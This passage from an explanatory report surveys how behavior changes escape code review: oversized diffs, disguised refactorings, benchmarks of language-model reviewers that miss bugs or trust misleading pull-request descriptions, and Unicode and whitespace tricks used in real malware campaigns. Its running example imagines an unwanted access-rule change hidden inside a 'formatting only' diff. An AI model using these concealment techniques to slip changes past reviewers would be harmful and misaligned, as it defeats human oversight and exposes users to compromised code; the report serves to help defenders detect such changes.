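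Rahman and colleagues also tried to measure what the reviewers missed. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to touch it was a bug fix, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit messages. The rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth, a very weak relationship. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for the largest. They suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context. But the measure flags more than half of all files, so it must include a lot of later work that no reviewer could have prevented. It is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that bigger pull requests let more bugs through.

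An experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) gives more direct support. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports that reviewers in the experiment performed significantly better on small changes than on long and complex ones.

### What splitting a change did not improve

If volume and mixture make reviewing harder, splitting a change by purpose should make it easier. di Biase and colleagues tested this with 28 developers and students, who reviewed two changes to a small Java game. One change gave an enemy character new behavior, and the other refactored the code by moving a method shared by all the enemies. The changes totaled about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted bugs. Half of the participants reviewed both changes in one pull request, and the other half reviewed them in two.

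Splitting the changes did not help reviewers find more bugs. Out of a possible 42 per group, the 14 reviewers with the combined version found 20 and the 14 with the split version found 17. Reviewers with the split version were not significantly faster, with a median review time of 12.7 minutes against 13.9 for the combined version, and they did not understand the purpose of the changes any better.

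The one clear gain from splitting the change was fewer false alarms. Reviewers of the combined version reported six problems that did not exist, while reviewers of the split version reported one. This difference was statistically significant, but it rests on seven comments, and the researchers tested several results without correcting for the number of tests. Reviewers of the split version also made more suggestions for improvement (19 against 7), but that difference was not statistically significant.

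The experiment by di Biase and colleagues is too small to rule out a useful improvement in finding bugs. They were partly trying to replicate an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks when the changes were split and took about the same time. A change of 100 lines also hardly tests the effect of volume, because a patient reviewer can read all of it whether or not it is split.

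Even so, the result is a reason not to expect too much from splitting alone. In the running example, someone would still have to check a 1,200-line formatting change after the split.

### Language-model reviewers

A language model doesn't get bored, so it might cope better with large changes than a human reviewer does. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can partly test this. Each task starts from a real pull request that introduced a bug, which a person later pointed out or fixed. An agent reviews the pull request without being told that there is a bug. It can search the code and run commands as well as read the diff, and it succeeds if the bug is among its five top-ranked findings. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and 800 from one company's private code.

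The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%.

The agents were less likely to find the bug in larger diffs. The odds of finding it fell by 41% for each standard deviation increase in diff size, measured on a logarithmic scale. An agent that finds 70% of the bugs in diffs of one size would find about 58% in diffs that are one standard deviation larger. The odds were also about 20% lower for diffs that mixed different kinds of change, such as source code, tests and configuration.

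The agents' odds of catching a bug were about half as high when the pull request fixed another bug as when it added a feature, even after allowing for size. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break. The running example would reach such an agent as a bug fix with a very large diff, so both its type and its size would lower the odds of detection. However, the odds were 2.6 times higher for bugs directly visible in the diff, and the example's diff shows both versions of the access rule.

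The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. The drop suggests that the main difficulty is recognizing the bug, though the agents may not have examined every line of the files they opened. In a few cases they believed what the pull request's author had written. In one, all the models approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a code comment both described what the condition was meant to do. An agent that trusts such descriptions could also trust the label "formatting only".

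The statistics on size come from comparing different pull requests. Yang and colleagues adjusted for the severity of the bug, its visibility in the diff and several other factors, but the bugs in large pull requests may still be harder to find in ways they did not measure. A cleaner test would take one pull request with a known bug, add more and more reformatting to it, and record when the reviewer starts to miss the bug.

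Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on writing fixes in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. They gave models all the files needed to repair a bug but made the input as long as 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Performance fell sharply. At that length, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none. Successful agents, which work in several steps, usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. At a guess of ten tokens per line, the running example's diff would be about 24,000 tokens. Both models in the long-input test are small, though, and repairing a bug is a different task from noticing one, so the results show only that irrelevant text can hurt performance when all the relevant text is present.

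*SWE-PRBench* (2026) offers similar evidence. Some of its review tasks involve problems that a reader can find only by comparing the changed code with unchanged code in the same file. Giving models more of the surrounding material should have helped, but every model's scores on these tasks fell sharply.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much more dramatic result. The researchers scored reviews from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of real problems a model finds with the share of its findings that are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.657 on diffs of under ten lines and 0.043 on diffs of over 150. But the short diffs were mostly artificial, each with one planted bug, while the long ones came from real projects. For the real diffs, the researchers generated the answer key automatically from the lines that a bug fix had changed, which are a poor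 guide to what a reviewer should say about the fix. The drop therefore mixes the effect of size with differences in the bugs and the scoring. One of the three researchers works for a company whose product reviews code.

The better evidence suggests that model reviewers do miss more in larger diffs, but the best of them still find many bugs in pull requests of ordinary size, and they have improved quickly. The median task in the open-source part of the benchmark changed 189 lines. The running example's diff is more than ten times as long, and none of these studies measured how well a current model finds one altered comparison among that many spacing changes.

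### Files that automated reviewers skip

An automated reviewer may also leave part of a change unread by design. According to GitHub (2026), its Copilot code review could not review pull requests of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines until GitHub removed the limit in August 2026. Few changes are that large, although one pull request by a coding agent ran to 16,881 lines.

GitHub's documentation says that Copilot still skips other types of files during review, including logs, some kinds of images, dependency management files, and files in places usually reserved for generated or third-party code. Administrators can exclude more files, which GitHub says Copilot will not review either. Bito's *Excluding files, folders, or branches with filters* describes similar settings for a competing product.

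These rules make sense because generated files can be enormous and comments on them are rarely useful, since a person should correct the program that generates them. Reading them also costs money. GitHub estimates that a review uses between 5 cents and $5 of credit, depending on the level of effort, and that the cost generally rises with the size of the pull request.

When the tool leaves no comments on a file, it may have found the file acceptable or never opened it. A developer who sees a finished review with no complaints may take it as approval of the whole pull request. This is more tempting with larger pull requests, because the alternative is to read everything. A team can avoid this mistake by listing what its tool skips and having a person or another check cover those files.

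A team's instructions to its reviewer can have the same problem. Copilot code review read only the first 4,000 characters of an instruction file until GitHub (2026) removed the limit in June. Before then, a team could have put "always check changes to the access rules" at the end of a long file without realizing that the tool would never read it.

### When a huge diff raises suspicion

The strict rule lets reviewers reject a 2,400-line diff that fixes a date bug. If they always did, the diff's size would be useless as cover, because it would draw attention to the change it was meant to hide.

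Rejecting an oversized diff works when the reviewer knows roughly how big the change should be. It is less awkward with an agent than with a colleague, and the agent can produce a smaller version in minutes. A team can also have a tool reject oversized diffs automatically.

Reviewers cannot rely on rejecting large diffs when a large diff is expected. A team that adopts a new formatter or changes its indentation will get pull requests that touch most of its files, and reformatting is no reason to reject them because it is their stated purpose. If one of these pull requests also contained the altered comparison, the reviewer would have no reason to suspect it from the size of the diff.

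Data on real pull requests suggest that size has a limited effect on whether reviewers accept a change. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained statistical models to predict which pull requests would be merged, using only information available at the start. The lengths of the description and title were more useful for predicting merges than most measures of the diff's size. Size was more useful for predicting how much work the review would take. The researchers also found that some pull requests looked risky because they touched several files, but reviewers accepted them quickly because such changes were routine in the project.

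These results are only suggestive. Reviewers had merged about 92% of the pull requests in the data, and the best model scored an accepted pull request above a rejected one only about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A long description may also go with careful work, so reviewers could be responding to the work rather than to the description. Pansuriya and colleagues did find slightly more discussion and longer waits for agents' pull requests, which may mean reviewers are somewhat more cautious with them.

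That caution could fade if large, harmless diffs become routine. Suppose that 1% of harmless bug fixes come with a huge reformat, compared with 30% of those that contain an unwanted change in behavior. A huge diff is then 30 times as common among the bad fixes, so reviewers have good reason to stop and look. Now suppose that agents start to reformat files in half of all bug fixes, good and bad alike. A huge diff is equally common in both groups, and its size no longer helps the reviewer to tell them apart. (The percentages are invented, but the same thing happens whenever harmless reformats become as common as suspicious ones.)

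A reviewer who has read 50 mass reformats and found nothing wrong learns that reading them closely isn't worth the time. Approving the next one after a quick look is sensible, and it will be the right decision nearly every time. But the habit makes a later behavior change easier to miss, even if no agent planned it. A team can keep the size of an edit useful as a warning by making large reformats rare and scheduling them in advance, so that reviewers are still surprised to find one inside a date fix.

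## Moved, reordered and rewritten code

A reviewer can also miss a change in a short diff, if the edit looks like a rearrangement of code that was already there. Beller (2017), in *diff.c*, gives an example in the message of the commit that added coloring of moved lines to Git. A function checks whether the user is authorized and then does something sensitive. A patch moves the function to another part of the file and swaps the two steps. In this shortened version, a call that deletes records stands in for the sensitive step:

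```diff
-void sensitive_stuff(void)
-{
-    if (!is_authorized_user())
-        die("unauthorized");
-    delete_records();
-}
 ... 200 unchanged lines ...
+void sensitive_stuff(void)
+{
+    delete_records();
+    if (!is_authorized_user())
+        die("unauthorized");
+}
```

The old function stops unauthorized users before doing anything else, but the new one stops them only after deleting the records. Both functions contain the same lines in a different order.

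This is hard to see in the diff because the diff program keeps the 200 unchanged lines in place and lists the whole function as removed above them and added below them. It doesn't link a removed line to its copy. A reviewer who looks for each of the six removed lines among the additions will find all six and may conclude that the function moved intact, but this check only shows that no line is missing.

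If the function had stayed where it was, the swap would have been easy to see, because the diff would have shown only the call that deletes the records, removed from below the check and added above it. Moving the function hides those two marked lines among ten others.

Beller points out that a reordering is easier to hide in a larger block of moved code. A reader can remember the order of six lines, but a 200-line function has 199 pairs of neighboring lines, and swapping any one pair could matter. Beller first tried to detect such swaps by comparing each line with its neighbors, but gave up because code is often repetitive. If the same three lines come before and after each of two checks, the checks can trade places and still have identical neighbors. This can also fool a person comparing the two blocks by eye, since the lines around each check look right.

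A test can miss the swap too. If it calls the function as an unauthorized user and checks only for the "unauthorized" error, it will pass on both versions. To catch the swap, it would also have to check that the records still exist.

### Pure and impure refactoring

*On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021) traces the usual standard for refactoring to Opdyke, who required the same inputs to give the same outputs before and after. To make this practical, he listed seven properties to check in advance, such as whether a new name clashes with an existing one. The standard compares only outputs, so it doesn't cover changes in timing.

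Many changes mix refactoring with other modifications. Choi, Fujiwara and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis*, call this impure refactoring, and use "pure refactoring" for changes that contain no other modifications and preserve external behavior. They also distinguish "floss" refactoring, in which programmers tidy code while adding features or fixing bugs, from "root-canal" refactoring, in which they restructure code as a separate task.

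An impure refactoring is not a problem if the author discloses it, because a reviewer who is told that a change moves a function and adds a feature knows to look for new behavior. The swapped authorization check is harmful because it is impure but looks pure. Commit messages are little help in telling pure refactorings from impure ones. Choi and colleagues cite a study that compared commit messages with the refactorings programmers had actually made and found the messages unreliable.

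### Edits that fail on one kind of input

Code can still give the right answer for nearly every input after a faulty edit. The following three examples are a move, an extraction and a logical rewrite.

Suppose a shop's checkout takes $10 off orders over $100, then gives free shipping if the total after the discount is over $95. An agent moves the shipping rule above the discount to put it next to the other shipping code. The rule now uses the total before the discount.

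For the extraction, suppose an agent takes the suspension check out of `canOpen`, the access rule from the running example, and puts it in its own method:

```js
canOpen(user, doc) {
  this.checkSuspended(user);
  return doc.level < user.clearance;
}
checkSuspended(user) {
  if (user.suspended) return false;
}
```

The line that returns false used to end `canOpen`. Now it ends only the new method, and `canOpen` ignores the result and carries on.

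Suppose an agent makes a logical rewrite, replacing `doc.level < user.clearance` with `!(doc.level >= user.clearance)`. The two expressions can give different results in JavaScript, although they are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. If a document has no level, both comparisons are false, and the `!` turns the second one into true.

| Edit | Input with the same result | Input that exposes the change | Before | After |
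|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | $80 order | $102 order | Pays for shipping | Ships free |
| Extraction | Active user, clearance 3, document level 2 | The same user, suspended | Refused | Allowed |
| Rewrite | Clearance 3, document level 3 | Clearance 3, document with no level | Refused | Allowed |

The checkout gives different results only for orders over $100 and up to $105. A test suite with a small order and a large one would miss that range.

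Real extractions go wrong in similar ways. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Spring Boot, a widely used Java framework. In October 2015 a developer moved nine lines of its startup code into a new method but did not pass the command-line arguments along. Four months later, a user who had upgraded reported that Spring Boot no longer loaded their configuration file. The nine lines would have looked familiar to a reviewer, who would have had to notice the missing arguments to catch the mistake.

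### How reviewers check refactorings

Reviewers rely heavily on tests. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (AlOmar, AlRubaye et al., 2021) surveyed 24 developers at Xerox who had written or reviewed refactorings of its printer software. When asked how they make sure a refactoring is correct, 23 named testing, 17 named manual checks, and nine named static checkers, which look for mistakes without running the code. The most common worry, shared by 17 developers, was that a refactoring would break something that used to work.

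Existing tests are a natural way to check a refactoring, because their results should not change. But they try only the inputs that somebody thought of earlier. The Xerox study gives two more reasons for caution. Developers who believe they have preserved behavior may not update the tests, and extracting a method creates new code with no tests of its own. The lack of separate tests is probably a minor problem at first, because tests of the original method usually still run the extracted lines. It matters more once other code calls the new method.

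Authors' descriptions could make reviewers' work easier, but often don't. In the same survey, 21 developers said they explain why they refactored, while only 8 said they name the type of refactoring. A reviewer can't check "improves readability" against the program's behavior, but can test "moves this function without changing it" in a minute by comparing the two copies.

*Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen, 2022) analyzed 384 review discussions from OpenStack, a large open-source cloud project. Some reviewers asked for tests to be added before refactoring, so that they could compare the new behavior with the old. Others warned that mixing refactoring with other changes could hide errors. The study sorted the reviewers' concerns into 28 types, only a few of which were about whether the code still did the same thing. The rest included coding style,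 missing documentation, merge problems and forgotten reviews. The sample was chosen from reviews that had taken a long time, so it mostly leaves out easy approvals, where a bad refactoring might slip through.

### Bugs that follow refactorings

*On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti, 2020) traced the lines changed by bug fixes in 103 Java projects back to the commits that had last touched them. Commits with a refactoring had 2.29 times the odds of leading to a later fix, even after adjusting for the number of added lines.

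That figure overstates the harm. The researchers read 384 of the suspicious commits and blamed the refactoring in 147 (38%). In another 68, the bug was older than the refactoring, which had only moved or regrouped the faulty code. In 95, the refactoring or the fix was part of a tangled commit, often a huge one, and a link between the two seemed unlikely. Even experts who had the fix and plenty of time found it hard to trace the bug in those commits, so a reviewer who sees only the original change is unlikely to do better.

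The risk also depends on the type of refactoring. Extracting a subclass had about twice the odds of other changes of leading to a fix, while renaming a method had about half. Horikawa and colleagues found that coding agents' two most frequent refactorings are renaming variables and changing their types. In the study by Di Penta and colleagues, both had about 0.6 times the odds of other changes. This is mildly reassuring about agents, but the study measured changes made by people, and an agent that rewrites a whole file to rename one variable can make mistakes far from that variable.

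Ferreira and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about refactoring. In 12 Java projects, they found that code with known design problems was less likely to turn out buggy if it had been refactored. The two results are compatible, since a refactoring can introduce a bug immediately and still make code easier to maintain for years. They also found that the best techniques for checking that behavior is unchanged would miss many of the bugs that refactorings did introduce.

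### Behavior changes in models' refactorings

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often language models change the behavior of code when they refactor it. They used differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on many generated inputs and compares the outputs. One mismatch shows that the versions differ, but if none is found, they may still differ on an untested input.

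The researchers gave six models 364 Python programs and asked for a simpler version and a faster version of each. They told the models to return the program unchanged if they could not improve it safely. After removing results that crashed or ran too long, the researchers tested the remaining 3,538 refactorings on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs each.

933 of the refactorings (26%) changed the program's output on at least one input. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplification was about as risky as optimization.

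The programs' existing tests missed 202 of these changes, which is 22% of the faulty refactorings and about 6% of all refactorings. If the 2,605 refactorings that weren't faulty all passed their tests, then about 7% of the refactorings a reviewer would see pass every test had changed behavior.

Having more tests did not seem to help. One collection of programs averaged 21 tests per problem and another averaged 3, but the tests in both missed about 22% of the faulty refactorings. The programs with more tests were also more complex, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of tests. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests may mostly have repeated the same paths through the code.

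These rates probably don't apply to the agents people use now. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, came out in 2024, and newer models should make fewer mistakes on such short programs. But real files are longer and depend on other files, and in the study the error rate was highest for the most complex programs. The measurement should now be easier to repeat, because *DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a tool that automates the fuzzing, which took a lot of manual setup in earlier studies.

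*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can carry out 1,099 pure refactorings that developers made in 18 Java projects. An agent built on GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on 39.4% of the compound tasks, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class.

To succeed, the agent had to produce code that compiled, passed the project's tests and contained the requested refactoring, so it did not necessarily break the program in the other 60.6%. It would fail if it performed a different, harmless refactoring, and it could still succeed if it changed behavior in a way the tests missed. The score therefore measures skill at refactoring, and the rate of unnoticed behavior changes in real projects could be much lower or somewhat higher than in the fuzzing study.

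### Language models as judges of equivalence

If tests miss some behavior changes, a team could ask a language model whether the old and new code are equivalent, but early results were poor. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models' accuracy differed between equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. On programs for graphics processors, o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the pairs that differed but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, apparently because it mistook heavily restructured programs for different ones. A reviewer with that bias raises many false alarms. Yet o3-mini also missed a serious change when the researchers took a pair it had correctly judged equivalent and deleted a line that makes parallel threads wait for each other.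 Without that line, threads can read data before other threads have finished writing it. The model still called the programs equivalent, and identified the problem only after a hint about the missing line.

Models can also be biased toward calling different programs equivalent, which is the more dangerous error in a review. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) tests language models on programs that people wrote in C++, Java and Python. GPT-o4-mini became more likely to make this error as the problems got harder.

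Models have improved a lot since then, at least on short programs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied one to five automatic edits to each of 418 short Python programs. Some sequences contained only harmless edits, such as renaming a variable or adding an unused one. Others also included one edit that changed behavior. Models had to judge whether the original and edited programs were equivalent and, if they weren't, pick the kind of harmful edit from a list of nine.

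This is close to a direct test of cover, because it adds harmless edits while keeping just one harmful edit. The table gives the share of correct answers with one edit and with five.

| Model | Equivalence, 1 edit | Equivalence, 5 edits | Harmful edit, 1 edit | Harmful edit, 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B, no request to reason | 98% | 79% | 94% | 18% |
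| Mistral-Small-24B | 99% | 92% | 94% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 61% | 71% | 3% |

The extra edits hardly affected the two strongest models' performance when the researchers asked them to reason step by step. Weaker models did much worse, and so did Qwen3-235B without that request. Mistral-Small-24B could usually tell that something had changed, but when four harmless edits were also present, it identified the edit responsible only about a third of the time. A team that uses a small, cheap model to screen diffs could therefore get a correct warning with a wrong explanation. The developer might check the flagged edit, find it harmless and dismiss the warning.

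A judge can also score high without being useful. GPT-4.1-nano correctly labeled 99% of the pairs that differed but only 12% of the equivalent pairs, because it answered "not equivalent" almost every time.

The harmful edits in this benchmark were fairly crude. One swapped plus and minus signs, and another turned "less than" into "greater than", which breaks a program for most inputs. None was as subtle as changing `<` to `<=`. The benchmark also leaves out formatting, long files and code that depends on other files. Saghatchian and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models of 2026, which would probably score close to 100% on the first two tasks.

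### The effect of the label

Some advice suggests approving pure refactorings quickly. If reviewers do this, an author could get less scrutiny just by calling a change a refactoring. Evidence that this happens is hard to find.

Project records, however, suggest that refactorings take longer to review and draw more discussion than other changes. AlOmar and colleagues found this at Xerox when they compared 161 reviews labelled as refactorings with 161 others by the same developers in the same parts of the software. In OpenStack, AlOmar and colleagues compared 5,505 reviews that had "refactor" in both the title and the description with 5,505 that were not about refactoring. The median refactoring received 9 comments, compared with 6 for the others, and took more than twice as long to review.

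But the OpenStack refactorings were also much bigger, with a median of 114 changed lines against 11, and they drew only one and a half times as many comments. Reviewers may have read each line of a refactoring less carefully, or many of the lines may have been simple renames and moves with nothing to discuss. The Xerox researchers did not match the reviews by size either. Neither study counted the bugs that reviewers missed, and a long discussion about naming would look the same in these records as a careful check of behavior.

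An experiment could separate the label from the size of the change, but a search for one with human reviewers found none.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato et al., 2026) had models review vulnerable code under 15 misleading descriptions and found that changing the description could change whether a model approved the same code. Describing the change as refactoring was one of the less effective approaches. These descriptions usually included a promise that nothing had changed, and the models could often see from the diff that this was false.

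That result doesn't show whether calling a change a "refactoring" makes a model more lenient than giving no description, because all 15 descriptions were misleading and the study had no neutral one for comparison. The changes also reversed security fixes and weren't surrounded by many harmless edits, so the false descriptions were easier to check than they would be in a 2,400-line diff. A useful experiment would plant one behavior change in a large diff, describe the diff as a refactoring to half of the reviewers, give the other half no description, and count how many in each group find the change.

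## Characters and spacing that mislead the reader

A patient enough reviewer could catch every behavior change described so far, because the diff shows the old and new text accurately, but patience doesn't help when the code on screen differs from the code the computer runs.

A source file is a sequence of numbers, each standing for a character in the Unicode standard. An editor or website displays those characters, while the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, reads the numbers directly. Some of Unicode's more than 140,000 characters change the order in which nearby characters are displayed, some look the same as other characters, and some are invisible. Even ordinary spaces can mislead a reader if they push code past the edge of the window.

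### Characters that reverse the display order

English runs left to right, while Hebrew and Arabic run right to left. When a line mixes them, Unicode's rules decide the display order, but a writer can override that order with invisible control characters. If someone puts a character that forces right-to-left order before the letters a, b and c, the screen shows c, b, a, but the compiler still reads a, b, c, the order stored in the file.

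*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) showed that these controls can disguise code. A control character in the middle of code usually causes an error, but most languages allow one inside a comment, which the compiler ignores, or a string, which the program treats as data. The display rules don't depend on where a comment or string ends, so a control character inside one can rearrange the rest of the line. By nesting several controls, an attacker can reorder the pieces of a line almost freely and make it display as different but valid code.

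For example, an access check can look like code when it is part of a comment. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a reviewer sees a test that only administrators should pass, but the program never runs it and tells an ordinary user that they are an administrator. Conversely, a `return` that seems to belong to a comment can end a function early, so a program that appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance leaves it at 100. An attacker can also make part of a string look like a comment after it, so a comparison between two apparently equal strings fails.

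The demonstrations worked in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity. Of these, only Solidity's compiler already had any protection, and it rejected some of the control characters but allowed others that work just as well.

A reader may still notice clues, such as a comment colored as if it were code or a cursor that jumps around when moved along the line with the arrow keys. Boucher and Anderson expected most developers to miss these signs, and an attacker could try several versions in the target's editor and choose one with no odd coloring.

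The researchers also looked for earlier uses of the trick. GitHub searched over a billion commits from January to mid-October 2021 for control characters left unclosed in a comment or string. It found 7,444 commits, but 98.8% of the results were false alarms, such as malformed strings in right-to-left languages. The rest included disguised JavaScript, a security tool's own example of the trick, and two cases in which recipients of the researchers' confidential warning tried the technique in public. The paper describes no clear attack on someone else's project.

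### How vendors responded

Boucher and Anderson began warning suppliers on July 25, 2021, and gave them 99 days before publishing. They contacted 19 companies and organizations, and nine committed to releasing a fix. Security teams tended to close the report at once when it didn't resemble a familiar kind of bug. Reports that named a specific product at risk worked best.

The suppliers that acted did so in different places:

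- **Code-hosting sites.** GitHub added a warning banner and a way to display the hidden controls. Bitbucket and GitLab also made them visible.
- **Editors.** Visual Studio Code, a popular editor from Microsoft, began to show the controls by default. Emacs began to highlight suspicious uses.
- **Compilers.** Rust's compiler now reports an error, and the C compiler GCC warns by default. The LLVM project put its check in a separate tool because of concerns about compiler speed. The Java team considered the problem one for editors to solve.

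In code review, a banner helps only if someone sees and understands it, while a compiler error can stop the automated build of a pull request even if every reviewer misses the problem. Boucher and Anderson favor compiler checks for a similar reason, since these checks protect people whichever editor they use.

### Look-alike letters

The Latin letter H and the Cyrillic letter Н look identical in most fonts, but compilers treat them as different letters. A program can therefore contain two functions that both appear to be named `sayHello` but do different things. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages Boucher and Anderson tested. GCC rejected the name, and Rust's compiler accepted it with a warning that it mixed confusable alphabets. A malicious function could imitate one that scrambles passwords, returning the correct result while also sending the original password to the attacker.

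Look-alike characters in web addresses are harder for a compiler to catch, because an address is usually a string. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, raised this problem in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). His example, described in heise's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co*, replaces the g in an address with a similar Armenian letter, so the program would connect to a different site. GitHub's diff marked the line as changed, but the old and new versions looked the same.

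A marked line with no visible change is suspicious in a small pull request, but not in a mass reformat, where every line is marked and most differ only in spacing. Suppose the 1,200-line reformat in the running example also replaced one letter of `suspended` with a Cyrillic look-alike. A reviewer could compare the old and new lines closely and still miss the change. The check would then read a property that doesn't exist and get `undefined`, which JavaScript treats as false, so suspended users could open documents again.

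### Characters that display as nothing

Some Unicode characters are invisible. Two strings that differ only by an invisible character look the same, but the program treats them as different. Invisible characters in function names are less of a threat, since nearly all the compilers that Boucher and Anderson tried rejected them. But Müller, writing for a company that sells a diff tool, describes an exception in which an invisible variable name makes an assignment look almost exactly like a comparison. None of the code-hosting sites tested at the time gave a warning.

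An attacker can also hide a whole program in invisible characters. Each character stands for a number, and a run of them encodes the program's text. The run looks like an empty string in the file. In March 2025, the security company Aikido found malicious packages that used this technique on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Aikido links the packages to GlassWorm, its name for the group behind a series of such attacks.

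Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, reports a larger wave that hit GitHub between March 3 and March 9, 2026. Aikido found at least 151 affected repositories and believes there were more, because many owners had already deleted theirs. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* combines several companies' findings and counts over 430 projects. In past attacks, the hidden program downloaded a second one that could steal passwords and access tokens.

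GlassWorm also hid its malicious text among documentation edits, new version numbers, small refactors and bug fixes that matched each project's style. Makari suggests the attackers may have used AI to write these changes, or may have adapted earlier commits and force-pushed them, overwriting the project's recorded history with altered versions. Makari adds that nobody could have tailored over 151 changes by hand.

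Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* reports only Aikido's suspicion about language models, but the number of repositories doesn't favor that explanation over the second. A script could add the same hidden text to hundreds of existing commits, and the visible parts would match each project's style because the project's own developers had written them. A commenter in Hacker News' *Glassworm Is Back* linked to an original commit in one affected project, Reworm, and to an amended copy. That supports the second explanation for Reworm but doesn't settle how the attackers made the other commits.

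The invisible characters could do nothing without a short piece of visible code in each file to turn them back into text and run it. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says in Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* that this code is typically a single line at the bottom. A careful reviewer could have asked why a version bump needed code that runs the contents of an apparently empty string. Cappos still blames inadequate security tools more than careless maintainers. That seems fair, since a computer can find a long run of invisible characters far more reliably than a person.

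### Code pushed off the screen

An attacker can hide code off the screen without unusual characters by typing a few hundred spaces after a normal line and putting the malicious code after them. If the editor doesn't wrap long lines, the code sits past the right edge of the window, and the only sign of it may be a longer scroll bar at the bottom.

*MAL-2026-12417* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, documents an August 2026 case in which an npm package named `post-css-transfer` imitated the popular `postcss`. Its main file contained the legitimate code, about a thousand characters of blank space, and then a program that fetched further instructions from the attacker and ran them. Benedetti, Caviglione and colleagues describe the same trick in *Software Evolution Metrics for the Detection of Trojan Code in npm Packages*, where an attacker had added a malicious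 line to the legitimate package `rand-user-agent`.

The largest campaign to use this kind of padding is PolinRider, which security companies link to North Korea. According to Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware*, the attackers pose as recruiters and ask developers to run a coding test that infects their computers. They then add malicious code to the developers' repositories, often at the end of a configuration file, after enough blank space to hide it from someone reading the file or its diff. In *North Korea Expands the Reach of PolinRider Supply Chain Attack Campaign*, a researcher at the security company Socket says the padding is hundreds or thousands of spaces long.

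The attackers also rewrite the developer's latest commit to include the new code, keeping its author, date and message, so someone who looks for recent commits will find nothing new. In March 2026 they altered all four repositories of Neutralinojs, a project with 8,400 stars on GitHub, and nobody noticed for three days.

The number of known victims has grown quickly. The first two rows below come from OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* (2026) and the third from its *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) reports the count in the last row, which was made by the security company Apiiro.

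| Count in 2026 | Repositories | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| March 8 | 675 | 352 |
| April 11 | 1,951 | 1,047 |
| July 9 | 4,367 | 2,152 |
| November | 7,609 | 2,330 |

Some of the early growth reflects better searching, because the first count missed hundreds of victims. But the campaign is still active. Apiiro found that the attackers hit 2,040 repositories between October 27 and November 6. They also keep changing their methods. In *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026), The Hacker News describes a newer version, found in 375 repositories, that hides in small Python utility and test files.

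These totals don't measure how often padding fools a reviewer. Of the 2,417 repositories that OpenSourceMalware added in July, 94% belonged to personal accounts, which may have had no second person to review changes. The attackers also used stolen access to overwrite commits directly, so they often didn't need a reviewer's approval. Still, 94% of the July cases involved configuration files, which developers tend to copy from a template and never read, so the attackers seem to choose places that get little attention.

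People planned and ran both GlassWorm and PolinRider, so the campaigns show that disguised code can get past the usual checks, but they are not evidence that coding agents tend to disguise their edits. An agent could still pass on such code by accident. Boucher and Anderson found that the control characters that reverse display order usually survive copying and pasting, so an agent that copies an example from a web page might copy them too.

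### Views that hide real changes

A reviewer's display settings can also hide a change, even if nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer. Many review tools can hide whitespace changes. Hiding them would remove most of the running example's diff and make the altered access rule easier to spot.

In Python, where indentation has meaning, the same setting can remove the one change that matters:

```diff
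 if user.is_guest:
     log_visit(user)
-if user.suspended:
-    return False
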